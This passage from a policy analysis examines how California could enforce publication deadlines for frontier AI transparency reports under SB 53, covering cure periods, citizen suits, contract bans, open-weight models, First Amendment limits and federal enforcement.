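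The register would cost little because developers would enter the dates themselves. It would also make enforcement more likely by giving officials a list of late reports. It would not be enough alone, since Google and xAI took weeks to publish their model cards in 2025 despite public criticism.

A cure period would make the register more forgiving of honest mistakes, but it has to be short. The developer in the example would owe nothing if it had the 30 days that clinical trial sponsors get after a notice, but would miss the cure deadline if it had three. For developers that miss the deadline, the fine should run from the release date. The clinical trial law counts only the days after the cure period, which would give every late developer some days without a fine.

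Even a three-day cure period is worth about $22 million per model to a developer if the notice arrives a day after release. A developer that releases a model every month could use it 12 times a year. The law could allow each developer one cure period every two years and keep the late date in the register regardless.

### Letting the public sue

The daily fine could be smaller if anyone could sue for it. With an 80% chance of enforcement, a fine of 4% of daily revenue would be enough, or about $155 million for the 21 days. Late reports suit private enforcement because the evidence is public and the central question is simple.

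The federal chemical reporting law requires citizens to give 60 days' notice before suing, which is longer than any of the three delays in 2025. Under *Steel Co.*, a company can block most of these suits by filing its overdue reports within that period. California could avoid these problems by requiring only a few days' notice, stating that later publication does not cancel the fine, and keeping these cases in its own courts.

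It would also have to decide how much to pay the plaintiffs. Proposition 65's quarter share of the penalty would be worth $39 million here, which is far too much when the plaintiff only has to compare two dates. Legal costs plus a reward of perhaps $100,000 should be enough. A larger reward would encourage suits over missing contact details and other trivial gaps.

Some legislators want to make it easier to sue AI developers for injuries rather than for late documents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft legislation for people harmed by AI systems. Such a law would seldom help with a missed deadline, because a plaintiff would have to show that an earlier report would have prevented the injury. Industry groups are wary of wider liability. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*, the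 technology association CCIA drew attention to a provision in the original RAISE Act that would have held developers liable for what others did with their models.

### Losing government contracts

A government could refuse to sign new contracts for a year with any developer that released a model without its report. This ban, like the loss of Form S-3, would follow automatically from the dates. If governments provide 2% of the example developer's revenue and a third of its government contracts come up for renewal that year, the developer would lose about $450 million in sales and $135 million in profit.

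A ban on government purchases would not affect a developer with no government customers. The penalty would be the same for a report one day late as for one three months late, unless the ban grew with the delay. Agencies might need the model, particularly for defence, and would ask for exemptions. Officials should check the report's date as well as whether it exists. Otherwise, most reports could still come late, as trial results did under NIH's grant controls.

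### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone copy the model and run it without the developer's help. Suppose a company with $50 million in annual revenue spends $500 million of investors' money on training, publishes the weights for free and releases its report 21 days later.

Of the eight remedies, only filing before release could work in time. A suspension order on day 12 could make the company remove its own copy, but not the thousands that other people had already saved. A kill switch would not solve this, because people could remove it from their own copies.

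Most of the financial remedies are also weaker. There are no sales to refund and no revenue to recover, except from any paid version the company runs itself. Governments can download the model without a contract. A fine of 12% of daily revenue comes to about $16,000 a day, or $345,000 for the whole delay, which is trivial for a company that spends $500 million on training. A minimum fine of 0.2% of the training cost would be $1 million a day, or $21 million in total. Whether that is enough depends on how much reputation and new investment the company gains by releasing early, which is very hard to estimate. A developer abroad with no assets in California might ignore the fine.

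The register could do more for open models than for models sold online. Open models spread mainly through a few hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face, and a platform could refuse to list a new frontier model until its report was in the register. Platforms could adopt this rule voluntarily. The rule would not stop a developer from sharing the files elsewhere, but it would slow the release while delay still helps.

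A waiting period for published weights could face a constitutional challenge. In 1999, a federal appeals panel in California ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that encryption source code was protected speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not precedent. Model weights are also less like writing than source code is, because nobody can learn an idea by reading them. Still, a waiting period that ends automatically would be easier to defend than a rule that lets officials decide whether to allow publication.

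### What the state can make a developer publish

A deadline is useless if the state can't require the document. The First Amendment limits laws that force companies to speak, and courts are much more willing to uphold requirements to disclose facts than requirements to express opinions.

The closest ruling concerns California's climate disclosure laws. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It held that it was probably unconstitutional to require companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or to assess how climate change might affect their business. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that these assessments called for predictions and value judgments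 on a politically contested subject.

By analogy, most of SB 53's basic transparency report should be safe, because it covers matters like a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. The summary of catastrophic risk assessments is more vulnerable because it can include forecasts. The state could reply that the summary concerns the developer's own product and reports tests already done. Both arguments are reasonable, but the climate ruling does not settle whether they would succeed.

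The same court is already considering a case about AI disclosures. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, reasoning that it gives the public information for choosing between models, according to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. But *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) quotes his warning that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

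Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts tied to the product rather than judgments. This suggests attaching the automatic penalties for missed deadlines to a list of facts and putting any risk forecasts in a separate duty. That would also make thin reports easier to spot, because a missing test result is more obvious than a vague forecast.

If a law separates its disclosure duties, the others are more likely to survive when a court strikes one down. But WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) warns that California could lose its valid emissions rules if the trial court finds that they cannot stand without the invalid one. The appeals court relied on studies showing that such reporting had cut emissions by 7% to 8%. California has no comparable figures for AI reports and would be wise to start collecting evidence of who reads them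 and what those readers do differently.

### Who would enforce the deadline

California's legislature weakened SB 53's enforcement provisions before passing the bill. Besides the cuts described earlier, it removed the attorney general's power to issue certain regulations, according to the California Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker law to lobbying by the technology industry. Daily fines or a waiting period would face the same opposition.

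A federal regulator might have more staff. In September 2026, senators proposed a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC normally must offer a penalty case to the Justice Department first, but it can sue by itself if the department does not act within 45 days. That gives it more independence than the FDA has over late side-effect reports.

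Other federal proposals could leave a gap in enforcement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June 2026 House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI because it fears they will slow development. A national deadline would spare developers from following several state laws, but it would need an enforceable penalty from its first day.

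Whoever enforces the deadline will need staff who can tell a complete report from an empty one. Singer and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* that California must improve its ability to evaluate AI systems. Developers could help fund these staff through fees, as drug companies have done for FDA reviewers since 1992. A fee of $100,000 per report would be less than one minute of revenue for the developer in the example. At 50 reports a year, it would raise $5 million, enough for perhaps 20 staff.
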